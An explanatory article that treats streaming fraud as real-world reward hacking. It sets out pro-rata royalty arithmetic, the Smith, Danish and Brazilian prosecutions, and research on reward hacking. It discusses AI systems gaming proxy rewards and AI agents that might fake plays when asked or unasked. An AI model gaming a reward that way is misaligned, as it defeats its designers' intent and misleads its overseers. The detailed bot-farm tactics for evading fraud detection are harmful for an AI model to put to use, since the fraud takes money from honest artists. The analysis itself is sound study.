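# Generated Music and Bot Listeners: Streaming Fraud as Real-World Reward Hacking

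## How does a play become money, and what is reward hacking?

Streaming fraud is the practice of faking plays of recorded music to collect royalties from streaming services, companies such as Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer that play music on demand and pay rights holders for it. In the simplest version, a person uploads tracks, opens bot accounts (accounts that software operates in imitation of a customer), sets them to play the tracks, and collects the money. With AI music systems, a person can now cheaply obtain thousands of generated tracks, recordings made wholly or mostly by such a system, without playing an instrument. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Music Streaming Fraud*, the page for an inquiry that the office opened in October 2026 at Congress's request, lists bot farms, click farms, playlist stuffing and account hijacking among the methods.

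AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores high on the measure its designers reward, but in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. Streaming fraud has the same structure, except that people do the hacking and the reward is money. Understanding why requires knowing exactly what a streaming service pays for.

### From the subscriber to the artist and the songwriter

A streamed track involves two sets of rights, one in the recording and one in the underlying song, and each is paid separately. Spotify takes its music revenue from subscriptions and advertising, subtracts taxes, card processing fees, sales commissions and similar costs, and pays out roughly two-thirds of what remains. About four-fifths of the payout goes to recordings and one-fifth to songs, so of every $10 in net revenue, recordings get about $5.30 and songs about $1.30. The share of revenue that a service sets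 aside for rights holders in a given period is called the royalty pool.

For recordings, Spotify pays royalties to a record label or a distributor rather than directly to the artist. A distributor is a firm that places independent artists' tracks on streaming services and passes the royalties back. Artists with a label receive what their contract specifies. Artists without one might pay a small fee to a distributor such as DistroKid or TuneCore and keep most of the royalties, according to ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*. This second route matters for fraud because it lets a person release music without first convincing a label that people want to hear it.

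The songwriter's money takes a different path. In the United States, services pay performance royalties to performing rights organisations such as ASCAP and BMI. They pay mechanical royalties, which cover the reproduction and distribution of a song, to the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that the Copyright Office designated under a 2018 law. Each month, services send the MLC money and data on what their customers played, according to its *How It Works*. The MLC matches the plays to songs that its members have registered, and pays the members. By September 2026 it had distributed more than $4.2 billion.

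The MLC's *Explanation of Statutory Rates for Digital Audio Mechanical Uses* (2024) gives the calculation, which the MLC repeats every month for each type of subscription or free offering on each service:

1. Set the total pool for songs, either as a percentage of the service's revenue or as a percentage of what it pays for recordings. Federal rules determine which applies.
2. Subtract the performance royalties that the service pays elsewhere.
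3. If the offering has paying subscribers and the remainder falls below a minimum amount per subscriber, raise it to that minimum.
4. Divide the result by all plays in the month to get an amount per play, and multiply that by the song's own plays.

The song's owners then split the money according to the shares they have claimed. A play counts once it reaches 30 seconds, or the full length of a shorter track. A play of a recording longer than five minutes counts as more than one, depending on the recording's length and not on how early the listener left.

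### The pro-rata formula

Both chains come down to the same division:

payment for a track = royalty pool × (plays of that track ÷ all plays)

This is pro-rata payment. Spotify's own word for it is "streamshare", and it works out the shares month by month and country by country: if an artist has 1% of all streams in a country, the artist's rights holders receive 1% of the recording royalties there. Nobody sets a price per play in advance. The amount per play is simply what comes out when the service divides the pool by the number of plays. (Under the main alternative, user-centric payment, a service divides each subscriber's own fee among the tracks that this subscriber played; artists' organisations have campaigned for it, as the Jamaica Gleaner (2024) reported.)

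Suppose a small service has a pool of $10,000 and 1,000,000 real plays in a month. A singer with 10,000 of those plays earns $100. Then a bot operator adds 250,000 plays of his own tracks.

| | Without bot plays | With bot plays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Royalty pool | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| All plays | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Amount per play | 1.0 cent | 0.8 cents |
| The singer | $100 | $80 |
| All other real artists | $9,900 | $7,920 |
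| The bot operator | $0 | $2,000 |

The singer earns $20 less, even though her audience did nothing different. With N real plays and B fake ones, honest rights holders keep N ÷ (N + B) of what they would have earned, and the operator takes the rest. They all lose the same percentage, so on most tracks the loss is a few dollars, which no artist could distinguish from a slow month. The Copyright Office says this dilutes the royalty pool for legitimately streamed works.

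The example simplifies by keeping the pool fixed. Michael Smith, an American musician whom prosecutors charged in 2024 over bot plays of AI-generated songs, paid subscription fees for his bot accounts, according to the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). Such fees enter the pool but barely change the result. If the operator in the example runs 20 accounts at $10 a month and two-thirds of the fees reach the pool, the pool rises to $10,133 and the singer gets $81.07 instead of $80. The operator spends $200 and collects about $2,027. Each additional play increases an account's claim on the pool without raising its subscription fee.

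### Generated music with real listeners

The same arithmetic applies to honest plays. If a new song catches on and subscribers spend extra hours playing it, the service divides the same pool by more plays, and every other artist earns less per play. Bot plays are therefore fraudulent because nobody is listening, not because they dilute the pool. One distributor's terms, which the indictment quotes, define streaming manipulation as the artificial creation, by human or non-human means, of plays that "do not represent bona fide end-user listening". This definition applies however the music was made, so it covers bot plays of a string quartet but not real listeners' plays of a generated track. Prosecutors allege that Smith himself started out with a music publicist's existing catalogue.

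Some services now restrict generated music, but for other reasons. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*, reported that on 4 December 2026 YouTube announced it would stop paying subscription royalties for music made entirely by AI, even where the audience is real. Such tracks keep their advertising revenue, and musicians who use AI as an aid still earn both kinds of income. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's recorded music business development, complained of a flood of low-effort tracks, though he said the financial impact on artists had not been significant so far. Tidal went further, announcing that from 9 December it would reject and remove wholly AI-generated tracks, as Giella (2026) reported in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*. Spotify and Apple Music only label AI music, according to MobileSyrup's *Tidal to ban AI-generated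 music in December* (2026), and Spotify's credits depend on artists volunteering the information, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*.

These rules determine which recordings may earn money, while rules against fraud determine which plays count. Tidal's *AI Policy*, in the version in force before the ban, treated the two separately. A wholly AI-generated recording earned no royalties but could stay on the service, whereas Tidal could remove one that impersonated an artist or showed unusual streaming activity. A person who uploads a generated track and finds an audience for it may therefore earn ordinary royalties on Spotify, only advertising money on YouTube and nothing on Tidal, without deceiving anyone.

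### Plays as a proxy

A streaming service intends to pay for listening, but it can't observe whether anyone is listening. It can observe that an account requested a track and that the player ran for 30 seconds. Spotify's explanation of streamshare refers to "people listening", but the formula counts streams, so a track played in an empty room counts as much as one played to a devoted fan.

The play count is thus a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone rewards in place of what they want. Proxies are common in online commerce. Advertisers pay for clicks because they can't observe interest directly, and shops feature well-reviewed products because they can't observe satisfaction directly. In each case, a payout rule turns recorded activity into money. Plays and clicks earn money directly, while good reviews earn it through extra sales.

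Play counts are a reasonable measure of listening as long as nobody has a reason to inflate them, since most people who play a song do want to hear it. They become less reliable when somebody has such a reason. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart for a 1975 paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that once people make a metric their target, "it ceases to be a good metric". The paper gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that ordinarily uses more bleach the more cleaning it gets done. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

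### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a way of training AI systems in which a designer writes a reward function (a rule that scores what the system does) and training shifts the system towards whatever scores higher. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for cases where an easy solution formally maximises the reward function but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make more of them.

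They trace the problem to several causes, and two of them fit streaming closely: the designer can observe the goal only in part, and a correlation that held under ordinary conditions breaks under pressure. Another of their causes fits less well. A system might tamper with the sensor or the memory that holds its score, which researchers call wireheading. A bot operator has no need for that. The service's counter works correctly, and it counts plays that did take place. (Breaking into the service's database to edit the counts would be the equivalent of wireheading.)

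Trained systems do behave this way. In 2016, an AI system playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, cites this case at the start.

Their definition compares policies, a policy being a complete way of behaving. Write T(π) for the true reward that a policy π brings on average, and P(π) for its proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

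P(π) < P(π′) while T(π) > T(π′)

A proxy is hackable if a change of behaviour can raise it while lowering what the designer wanted. For example, a robot might be rewarded only for cleaning the attic in a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen are equally worth cleaning. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 2. The proxy is hackable because it ranks the worse outcome higher. Rewarding the robot for both the attic and the bedroom would be safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher on that proxy and has a lower true value than another.

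For streaming, let π be "release a song that 10,000 people play" and let π′ be "upload tracks and have bots play them 250,000 times". Switching from π to π′ raises royalties but reduces the number of human listeners from 10,000 to zero.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a system may choose among all possible policies, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Random policies can blend behaviours in any proportion, so two non-constant scores that rank policies differently will rank some pair of blends in opposite orders. If the list of permitted policies is finite, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Applied loosely to payout rules, these results suggest that no count will hold up against every strategy, and that restricting what participants can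 do may help where a better count would not.

But the definition is strict, because it depends only on whether a harmful change exists. Whether anyone will find that change has to be tested by experiment. Skalse and colleagues cite one experiment in which Alexander Pan and others built deliberately imperfect proxies for nine training settings and saw reward hacking in five. In some experiments the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising, so early success was no evidence of safety. The problem persists. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a dataset of 331 environments open to reward hacking, with 3,632 recorded exploits, and *SimHack* (2026) is about predicting the onset of reward hacking before training begins.

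Applying the term "reward hacking" to people stretches it a little, although Skalse and colleagues do so when they mention universities that reject their best applicants to look selective. A laboratory can retrain a system that hacks its reward, but a streaming service never trained the bot operator and can only change the payout rule, withhold the money or close the account.

### Who does the cheating

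Bots, AI music systems and AI agents all count as automation and are easy to confuse. A musician who wants higher royalties could end up with fake plays in three ways.

- **A person cheats with automated tools.** The musician sets up software that plays her tracks all day. The software follows fixed instructions, and every decision to deceive is hers. The allegations against Smith belong here, even though AI made the songs, because the music system had no part in deciding what to do with them.
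- **An AI agent cheats because a person asked.** An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. The musician tells one to fake the plays, and it does. The intention is still hers, but the agent could have refused, and it may supply skill that she lacks.
- **An AI agent cheats unasked.** The musician tells the agent to raise her royalties and says nothing about how. The agent arrives at fake plays by itself, much as the boat arrived at its circles.

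The agent itself is reward hacking, in the machine-learning sense, only when it exploits the rule without being asked. Evidence about one of these situations does not automatically apply to the others. A conviction for streaming fraud can show that a payout rule was exploitable and that doing so was profitable, but it takes experiments on AI agents to find out whether one with the same goal and tools would do the same.

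## How did Michael Smith earn $8 million from songs that only bots played?

From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, collected millions of dollars in royalties on tracks that he had bot accounts play. A federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6, 2026. In the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), prosecutors describe the case as the department's first criminal case over AI-assisted streaming fraud. The case is unusually well documented because prosecutors quote years of Smith's emails, including one in which he calculated what the bots should earn.

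Most of the detail comes from accusations in the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of September 2024. Smith has since pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud (fraud carried out over electronic communications), so he doesn't dispute that the scheme existed. But no jury tested the individual dates, amounts and conversations, because the case never went to trial. Claims about people whom the indictment describes but doesn't charge need even more caution.

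### Half a cent, 661,440 times a day

Smith began without AI. In 2017 he had bots play his own catalogue, according to his lawyers' letter to the court, which Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) summarises. Prosecutors say he also used a music publicist's catalogue early in the scheme.

Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the United States and abroad to register streaming accounts under invented names. He usually chose family plans, which cost less per user than individual ones, and paid with company debit cards he had obtained for made-up employees. Software on rented cloud computers then kept the accounts playing his tracks. Between about 2020 and 2023, Smith moved $1.3 million of his royalties onto the cards to pay the subscription fees.

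On October 20, 2017, he emailed himself a breakdown of what the operation could produce:

- 52 cloud computing accounts × 20 bot accounts on each = 1,040 bot accounts
- 1,040 bot accounts × 636 plays a day = 661,440 plays a day
- 661,440 plays × half a cent = $3,307.20 a day
- $3,307.20 a day = $99,216 a month, or $1,207,128 a year

An account that plays 636 tracks in 24 hours starts a new one every 2 minutes and 16 seconds. At that rate, a subscriber who listened for two hours a day would play 53 tracks, so each bot counted for as much in the royalty formula as 12 such subscribers.

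The email was a forecast of what the accounts could do, but some later coverage presents it as what they did. The distributor iMusician, for example, wrote of up to 661,440 fake streams a day from 2017 to 2024, although Smith's later totals imply a much higher rate. The price per stream in the email was also a guess. In February 2024 Smith put his results at $12 million from 4 billion plays, or 0.3 cents each. That was less per play than he had guessed, but he made up the difference with more plays.

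### Too many plays on one song

At the rate in the 2017 email, Smith's bots would generate about 241 million plays a year. He owned only a small catalogue. If he had spread those plays over 200 tracks, for example, each track would have had about 1.2 million plays in a year, even though its artist had hardly any public following. CMU, a music trade publication, points out that this kind of fraud should in theory be the easiest for a service to spot, because little-known tracks by artists who don't exist anywhere else suddenly attract large numbers of plays, often from relatively few accounts.

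"If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," Smith wrote in May 2019. He had already tried to get more music by offering his bots to other musicians, who would either pay him for plays or share their royalties with him. According to prosecutors, this brought in far too few songs.

In 2018 Smith began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company. In the indictment, prosecutors call both co-conspirators but don't name them, and they charge only Smith. What follows about the two is therefore the prosecutors' account, which neither has had to answer in court. In October 2018 Smith started using bots to play generated songs. The promoter called the first plays a "proof of concept" and, once they had reached the hundreds of thousands, wrote that "we've proved the model works".

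Under a February 2019 contract, the AI company would supply Smith with between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, which he would own outright. He would pay the company $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' streaming revenue, whichever was more. By June, when Smith reported earning about $110,000 a month, 15% would have been $16,500, or between $1.65 and $16.50 for each song delivered that month. Few human musicians could have supplied songs that cheaply, and none could have done so in that quantity.

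The songs arrived as audio files named with random letters and numbers. Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artist names to make them look like the work of real people. One song was called "Zygotic Washstands", and the artists included "Calm Baseball" and "Camel Edible". In March 2019 the chief executive wrote to Smith that "this is not 'music,' it's 'instant music' ;)". The Justice Department called the fraud "super intelligence-assisted" in its press release, which exaggerates how sophisticated it was.

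The generated songs did not earn anything by themselves, as far as the indictment shows. The bots produced the revenue, and the songs let Smith spread the bots' plays more thinly. Under pro-rata payment, 661,440 plays a day bring in the same total however many tracks share them:

| Tracks sharing the plays | Plays per track per year | Yearly royalties at half a cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1,207,128 | $1,207,128 |
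| 10,000 | 24,143 | $1,207,128 |
| 100,000 | 2,414 | $1,207,128 |

Prosecutors illustrate the same idea by saying that if somebody spreads a billion fake plays over tens of thousands of songs, "each song would only be streamed a couple of times". That understates the number, since a billion plays over 50,000 songs is 20,000 plays each. Their point still holds, because 20,000 plays over several years is ordinary for a minor artist.

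Smith's emails strongly suggest that he wanted so many songs to avoid being caught. In October 2018 he wrote that to avoid trouble "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". In December he wanted "a TON of songs fast" to get around the services' anti-fraud policies, and in June 2019 he asked for another 10,000 so that he could "spread this out more". Prosecutors also say that better AI made detection less likely, citing an August 2020 email in which the chief executive told Smith that song quality had improved 10 to 20 times and that the system could now produce vocals. They may be right, but the emails they quote from Smith are about the number of songs, not how they sounded.

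AI was not essential to faking plays, which Smith was already doing without it in 2017. It removed the limit on how far he could expand before somebody noticed. Anybody with a large enough catalogue of human recordings could have run the same scheme, but such a catalogue is hard to get.

### Ten thousand accounts, and a comparison with Taylor Swift

By June 5, 2019, eight months after the first generated songs, Smith counted 88 million plays. He was earning about $110,000 a month, more than the $99,216 he had projected in 2017.

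The operation kept growing, and at certain points Smith had as many as 10,000 active bot accounts, according to the indictment. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reported that Smith used up to 10,000 "at a time", but prosecutors said only that he ran "over a thousand" simultaneously at the scheme's height. Smith's own total of four billion plays between the start of 2019 and February 2024 averages a little over 2 million a day. At the pace in his 2017 email, about 3,400 accounts would have been enough, so 10,000 was probably a peak or included accounts that sat idle for much of the time.

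The most widely repeated figure in the case is that bots played Smith's generated songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music in April 2023, while Taylor Swift's entire catalogue had 9.3 million plays. Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026) attributes the comparison to the Justice Department. The department says its press release announcing the sentence drew on charging documents, other public filings and court proceedings. The indictment does not mention Swift, so the comparison presumably comes from a later filing or a hearing.

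According to Novaknown, the figures for Smith and Swift both cover only plays on family plans. Some other reports apply that limit only to Smith's plays or leave it out. Smith put his bots on family plans, whereas Swift's fans also listen through individual subscriptions and free accounts, so the figures don't show that Smith had more plays than Swift on YouTube Music overall.

The figures are still remarkable, and they fit the rest of the evidence. Spread over 30 days, 80.9 million plays on one service is 2.7 million a day, about what 4,240 accounts would produce at the 2017 pace. At 0.3 cents each, the plays would have been worth about $243,000.

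The comparison also shows the weakness in how Smith hid the fraud. Spreading the plays across many thousands of songs made each song look unremarkable, but it didn't reduce the total that went to him. Someone checking songs one at a time could miss the fraud, but adding up all the plays behind each payee would have shown an almost unknown person getting more plays than one of the most popular singers in the world.

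### Who noticed, and who kept paying

Companies in the royalty chain challenged Smith at least four times before prosecutors charged him. He denied everything each time, either himself or through representatives.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Smith's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2018 | A distributor based in Manhattan | Told him that one song showed signs of streaming abuse | Said he had "no intentions of committing streaming fraud" and asked the firm to release the song anyway |
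| October 2018 | The same distributor | Cited reports of abuse from several services and said it planned to remove all his releases | "This is absolutely wrong and crazy!" He asked how to appeal |
| March 2019 | A streaming service | Told a different distributor that it believed he had faked plays | Denied it to both companies and demanded proof |
| March and April 2023 | The MLC | Halted his royalties and confronted him | His representatives denied any manipulation and said he had written the songs himself |

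The first warning came months before Smith ran bots on generated songs, and the services that complained to the distributor in 2018 had evidently noticed something too. Smith's December email refers directly to the companies' anti-fraud policies, so their controls clearly influenced him, pushing him towards generated music. Novaknown argues that the October 2018 warning taught him how to avoid the next one, but the dates are too vague to establish that. His first quoted email about needing more content is from October 4, and prosecutors place the warning only "in or about" that month.

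Each control also covered only part of the money. The Manhattan distributor could take down only the releases it handled, and it is unclear from the indictment whether it carried out its threat. Five months later, Smith was working with another distributor, and in March 2023 he promised a third, based in Florida, that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming. Prosecutors do not say whether any of these firms knew of the others' suspicions when they accepted his music.

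The streaming service that acted in March 2019 did more than warn Smith. He complained to it that "you have withheld money that is owed to me" and demanded that it reinstate his music, so it had apparently both stopped paying him and taken tracks down. This contradicts Novaknown's statement that the services simply kept paying until 2024, since at least one stopped for a time. However, Smith's denial refers to "my two albums", and by then he was receiving thousands of generated songs a week to release under other names. Three months later he reported an income of $110,000 a month. Whatever the service withheld, he received enough money from elsewhere, and possibly from the same service, for the business to grow.

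The MLC had firm legal grounds for halting his payments in 2023, because federal regulations make manipulated plays ineligible for the royalties it distributes. It may also have been better placed than a distributor to notice him. A distributor saw artists called Calm Baseball and Camel Edible, but the MLC pays the owners of songs, and Smith's representatives were presenting him as the songwriter. The huge catalogue had made each song inconspicuous, but it looked impossible as the work of one person, and his representatives had to explain to an MLC employee how he was able to "compose and record music so quickly".

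His representatives replied that Smith was the "human" author and that he used the same promotion companies as the major labels. They also complained that the MLC would not show them proof. Neither of the first two claims would have shown that people were playing the songs, since bots can stream a song no matter who wrote or promoted it.

The scheme continued after the MLC's decision because the MLC controlled only part of the songwriting money, and recordings earn far more than songwriting. The 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music came in April 2023, when the MLC was already confronting Smith. Prosecutors date the end of the fraud to 2024, the year they charged him.

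No published breakdown allows a fair comparison of the companies involved. The indictment omits the name of the service that withheld money in 2019, the amount each service paid and the amount the MLC held back. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the safeguards stopped a large share of what Smith would otherwise have collected or very little.

### $8 million, $10 million or $12 million

Accounts of the case give three different totals, and each has a different origin.

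The highest figure comes from Smith himself, who boasted in the February 2024 email that his music had generated "$12 million in royalties since 2019". He had reason to exaggerate, and "generated" may cover money that the MLC or a service had refused to release. The figure also excludes 2017 and 2018.

Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Smith had fraudulently obtained "more than $10 million" over the whole scheme. Neumeister (2024) gave that figure when reporting the arrest for the Associated Press, and some articles still used it after Smith was sentenced, including *AI Music Fraudster Forced To Face The Music With 18-Month Sentence* (Leong, 2026).

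The lowest figure is $8,091,843.64, which Smith agreed to forfeit when he pleaded guilty, as The Music Network reported. This is the best figure for what he gained, since both sides accepted it and the judge made it part of the sentence. It may differ from the total the services paid out on fake plays.

Coverage of the plea doesn't explain the gap between $8.09 million and $10 million. Smith may have kept only 80% of the royalties, since he wrote in a June 2019 email that the chief executive and the promoter were each receiving 10% of the income. If they had received those shares throughout, royalties of $10.11 million would have left him with $8.09 million. The match may be a coincidence, because Smith was collecting money before he worked with either of them, and his contract with the AI company gave it 15% rather than 10%. Prosecutors may also have settled for the amount they could prove.

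### The plea and the sentence

Smith at first pleaded not guilty and was released on $500,000 bail, according to Music Business Worldwide. He faced three charges, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison: wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a money laundering conspiracy over his use of the royalties to pay for more bots. On March 19, 2026, he pleaded guilty before Judge John G. Koeltl to a single conspiracy count with a maximum of five years. Complex reported that the plea agreement pointed to a sentence of 46 to 57 months.

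Prosecutors asked for roughly four years in prison. Smith's lawyers asked the judge for no prison time, arguing mainly that the fraud had done little harm. In their letter to the court, which Novaknown quotes, they called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and wrote that "no individual artist or songwriter suffered meaningful financial harm".

The defence was probably close to right that individual artists lost little. If a million artists had shared the loss of $8.09 million equally, each would have lost about $8 over seven years. The losses were in proportion to real plays, so successful artists lost more than that and most others lost less. But the defence needed the judge to conclude that the offence was therefore minor, which doesn't follow. Someone who takes a cent from each of 800 million bank accounts has stolen $8 million. Small losses also make this kind of fraud harder to stop, since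 no single musician has enough at stake to investigate it.

(Novaknown goes too far in the other direction when it argues that Smith spread the theft thinly so that no victim would notice, and that his emails prove it. The emails are about spreading plays across his own songs, to keep the services from noticing. The royalty formula spread the losses across everyone else's songs without any effort from him.)

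Koeltl rejected the defence's argument, saying, "The victims are the artists." He called the fraud "extremely serious" and stressed how long it had lasted, according to Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. The prosecutor Nicholas Chiuchiolo told Koeltl that Smith "knew from the very beginning that what he was doing was wrong" and had lied when services questioned him. Smith's repeated denials from 2018 onwards support Chiuchiolo's claim, because someone who believed he had found a permitted way to promote music would have had little reason to deny using it.

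According to Novaknown, the lawyers also argued that faking plays is common across the music business, even among major labels, and that the court shouldn't punish one man for the "ills of an industry". If the practice is that common, other people should be investigated too, but that doesn't change what Smith took. Because of Smith's plea, no one had to test the claim.

The two sides also disagreed about deterrence. Smith's lawyers said the "enormous media attention" around his conviction was already a warning to others. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people were more willing to try streaming fraud because of a "perceived lack of a legal risk", and that only a prison sentence would change this. Neither side could offer much evidence, since no US court had sentenced anyone for such a scheme. Smith's history somewhat supports the alliance's view. Over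 five years, companies warned him, withheld his money and threatened to remove his music, but he carried on. These measures only put at risk income that he had no right to.

Smith cried in court. "I broke the law, I lied, I cut corners," he said, adding that he would accept any punishment. Judge Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, less than half the low end of the range in the plea agreement, followed by two years of supervised release. Cooke reports why the judge thought prison was necessary, but not why he went so far below what prosecutors had requested.

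The judge also ordered Smith to forfeit the full $8,091,843.64. This forfeiture takes away the proceeds of his crime and is not an added penalty, although Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* calls it a fine. Smith said he hopes to earn the money by working in audio production after his release. The money goes to the United States, and the reports of the sentencing describe no plan to pass it on to the musicians and songwriters whose payments had shrunk. Calculating what each of them was owed would require removing the fake plays from about seven years of monthly royalty pools on at least four services, then dividing every pool again.

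## Who else has been prosecuted over fake streams, and what are lawmakers doing?

A Danish court convicted a man of streaming fraud in March 2024, six months before US prosecutors charged Smith. Lewis Silkin's *AI hits a sour note in US streaming fraud lawsuit* (2024) calls Smith's prosecution "the first criminal case of its kind", but that is true only of fraud with generated music. Prosecutions are still rare, but they help to separate what generated music adds from what bots can do with any music.

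### Denmark: 69 accounts and 689 tracks

The Danish defendant was a music executive who had worked in distribution. Danish media did not name him while he could still appeal, according to CMU's *Prison sentence for unnamed Danish music executive* (2024). He released 689 tracks under his own name and collected royalties on artificial streams of them. Thirty-seven of the tracks were edited copies of other musicians' recordings, according to Rights Alliance's *Dane Sentenced to 1,5 years in prison in Historic Streaming Fraud Case* (2024). The Rights Alliance, a Danish group that acts for rights holders, reported him to the authorities in 2018 and knows of no generated music in the case.

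The copying seems to have led to his discovery. A member of the folk group Trias found one of the band's recordings on Tidal, shortened and at a different tempo, and another musician found his own music under a different name. In 2017 people alerted the Rights Alliance to unusual activity on several services, and it investigated before taking the matter to Spotify.

The small number of accounts stood out in the data. CMU reported that the man had set up 69. Thomas Heldrup of the Rights Alliance told the Danish music site Gaffa that some tracks went from no plays to 8,000 in a day or two. Even if all 69 accounts had played such a track for two full days, each would have had to play it about 58 times a day. Spotify's evidence apparently also showed one user playing the same playlist nearly 600 times a day for three days. That is about once every 2 minutes and 24 seconds, so the figure probably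 refers to plays of single tracks from the list. If so, it is close to the 636 plays a day Smith planned for each bot.

The man's income was odd too. For a while he was Denmark's 46th highest-earning musician, just below the singer Anne Linnet, although no radio or television station had broadcast his music and nobody had promoted it. An audience that large would normally leave some trace outside streaming.

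These patterns pointed to fraud, and the man admitted in court that the plays came from accounts he had created, so the judges did not have to infer who was responsible.

Wired's figure of 5.5 million plays in one week for the 244 tracks in the case is probably wrong. Most of the plays reportedly came from 20 accounts, and CMU calculated that each account would have needed about 39,000 plays a day, or 27 a minute. If a play has to last 30 seconds to count, one player can register at most two a minute. Gaffa's figure of around 36,000 plays in a week is easier to believe, since it comes to 257 a day for each of the 20 accounts.

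The two courts that heard the case set different losses:

| | District court, March 2024 | High Court, February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Royalties gained by fraud | At least DKK 2 million | At least DKK 3.5 million |
| Confiscated from the man | DKK 1 million | DKK 1.5 million |
| Confiscated from his company | DKK 1 million | DKK 2 million |
| Fine for the company | DKK 200,000 | DKK 300,000 |
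| Prison sentence | 18 months | 2 years |
| Time he must serve | 3 months | 3 months |

Prosecutors had alleged more than DKK 4.5 million, according to Rights Alliance's *Music Streaming Fraud Worth Millions* (2024). Each court settled on a minimum and confiscated exactly that amount, which suggests the judges counted only the royalties they considered proven. The High Court cited evidence of extensive fraud when it raised the figure to DKK 3.5 million (about £392,500), but the summary in Rights Alliance's *High Court Increases Sentence in Streaming Fraud Case* (2025) does not include the calculation. The Rights Alliance dates the fake plays to between 2013 and 2016, whereas CMU says they lasted until 2019, a year after the group reported him.

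The High Court added six months to his total sentence but did not increase the time he must spend in prison, a detail that some coverage, such as heise's *AI streaming fraud*, omitted. CMU's *Danish High Court increases streaming fraudster’s sentence after appeal review* (2025) explained that in February 2025 he could still ask for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, and that under Danish law he would not go to prison until he had exhausted his appeals.

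Both this case and Smith's moved slowly. The Rights Alliance reported the Danish man in 2018, the same year a distributor first warned Smith, and neither man faced a criminal court until 2024. Before the Danish trial, the Rights Alliance warned that the delay could lead to a lighter sentence. The state paid half of the Danish man's legal costs to compensate him for the wait.

### Brazil: generated songs and stolen ones

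In December 2024, the cybercrime unit of the Goiás state prosecutor's office in Brazil arrested a man over more than 400 tracks on Spotify. The tracks had received over 28 million plays and earned him about $65,000, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Brazilian authorities make arrest in uploading of 400 fake tracks to Spotify*, which relied on a statement from IFPI, the record industry's international trade group. Investigators allege that he stole 36 of the songs from local composers who had shared them in promotional WhatsApp groups. They also found that he had used AI to generate tracks, but the charges did not cover this when IFPI announced the arrest.

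The regional newspaper Tribuna de Minas reported in *Pai do filho de Marília Mendonça aparece em esquema de roubo* that the man had set up 209 fake artist profiles with forged documents and kept computers playing the tracks in a mansion in the state of Pernambuco. It also reported that he confessed during the investigation and that the authorities later released him. The article didn't mention a trial, so these remain allegations. It is also not known how many of the tracks were generated.

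The reports give different figures for the money involved. IFPI's figures work out to 0.23 cents a play, close to the 0.3 cents that Smith reported. Tribuna de Minas put the harm to artists and composers at more than R$6 million, roughly $1 million at the time. Over 28 million plays, that would be about 3.5 cents each, more than ten times Smith's rate. Either the larger sum includes something other than royalties on those plays, or it is wrong.

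Like Smith, the man appears to have spread the plays across many invented artists, with about two tracks per profile. Each track still averaged about 70,000 plays. Tribuna de Minas says that AI made the fraud harder to detect because the songs resembled real artists' work. That is plausible, but the newspaper gives no evidence that a service missed the fraud for this reason.

The Danish case suggests another way generated music could help a fraudster avoid detection. The members of Trias could recognise their own recording, but a newly generated track usually has no earlier performer who might come across it and complain.

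### Sellers of fake plays

Some people buy fake plays instead of producing them. According to CMU, sellers often promise "organic growth" and tell musicians that a few thousand plays will prompt a service's recommendation system to promote a track. CMU's industry sources also described people at record labels who faked plays to win bonuses, pass a probation period or inflate a catalogue's revenue before selling it. In those cases an employer or a buyer loses money, as do the musicians who share the royalty pool. Simkins' *Midweek Music Update* (2026) listed a class action, which is a civil rather than a criminal case, alleging that the rapper Drake used an online casino to fund artificial streams.

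Brazil has pursued the sellers most visibly. Prosecutors in São Paulo launched Operation Authêntica in 2023 with support from IFPI, and it has produced three civil rulings:

- The court in the first case ordered Seguidores Marketing Digital to stop selling fake followers, likes and streams, to pay damages and to suspend its web domains. The company appealed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *IFPI applauds ‘landmark’ Brazil court ruling in streaming fraud case*.
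- The next ruling was against TurbineDigital, which sold fake engagement on YouTube, TikTok, Twitch and Instagram, as Music Business Worldwide's *São Paulo court issues new streaming fraud ruling* reported.
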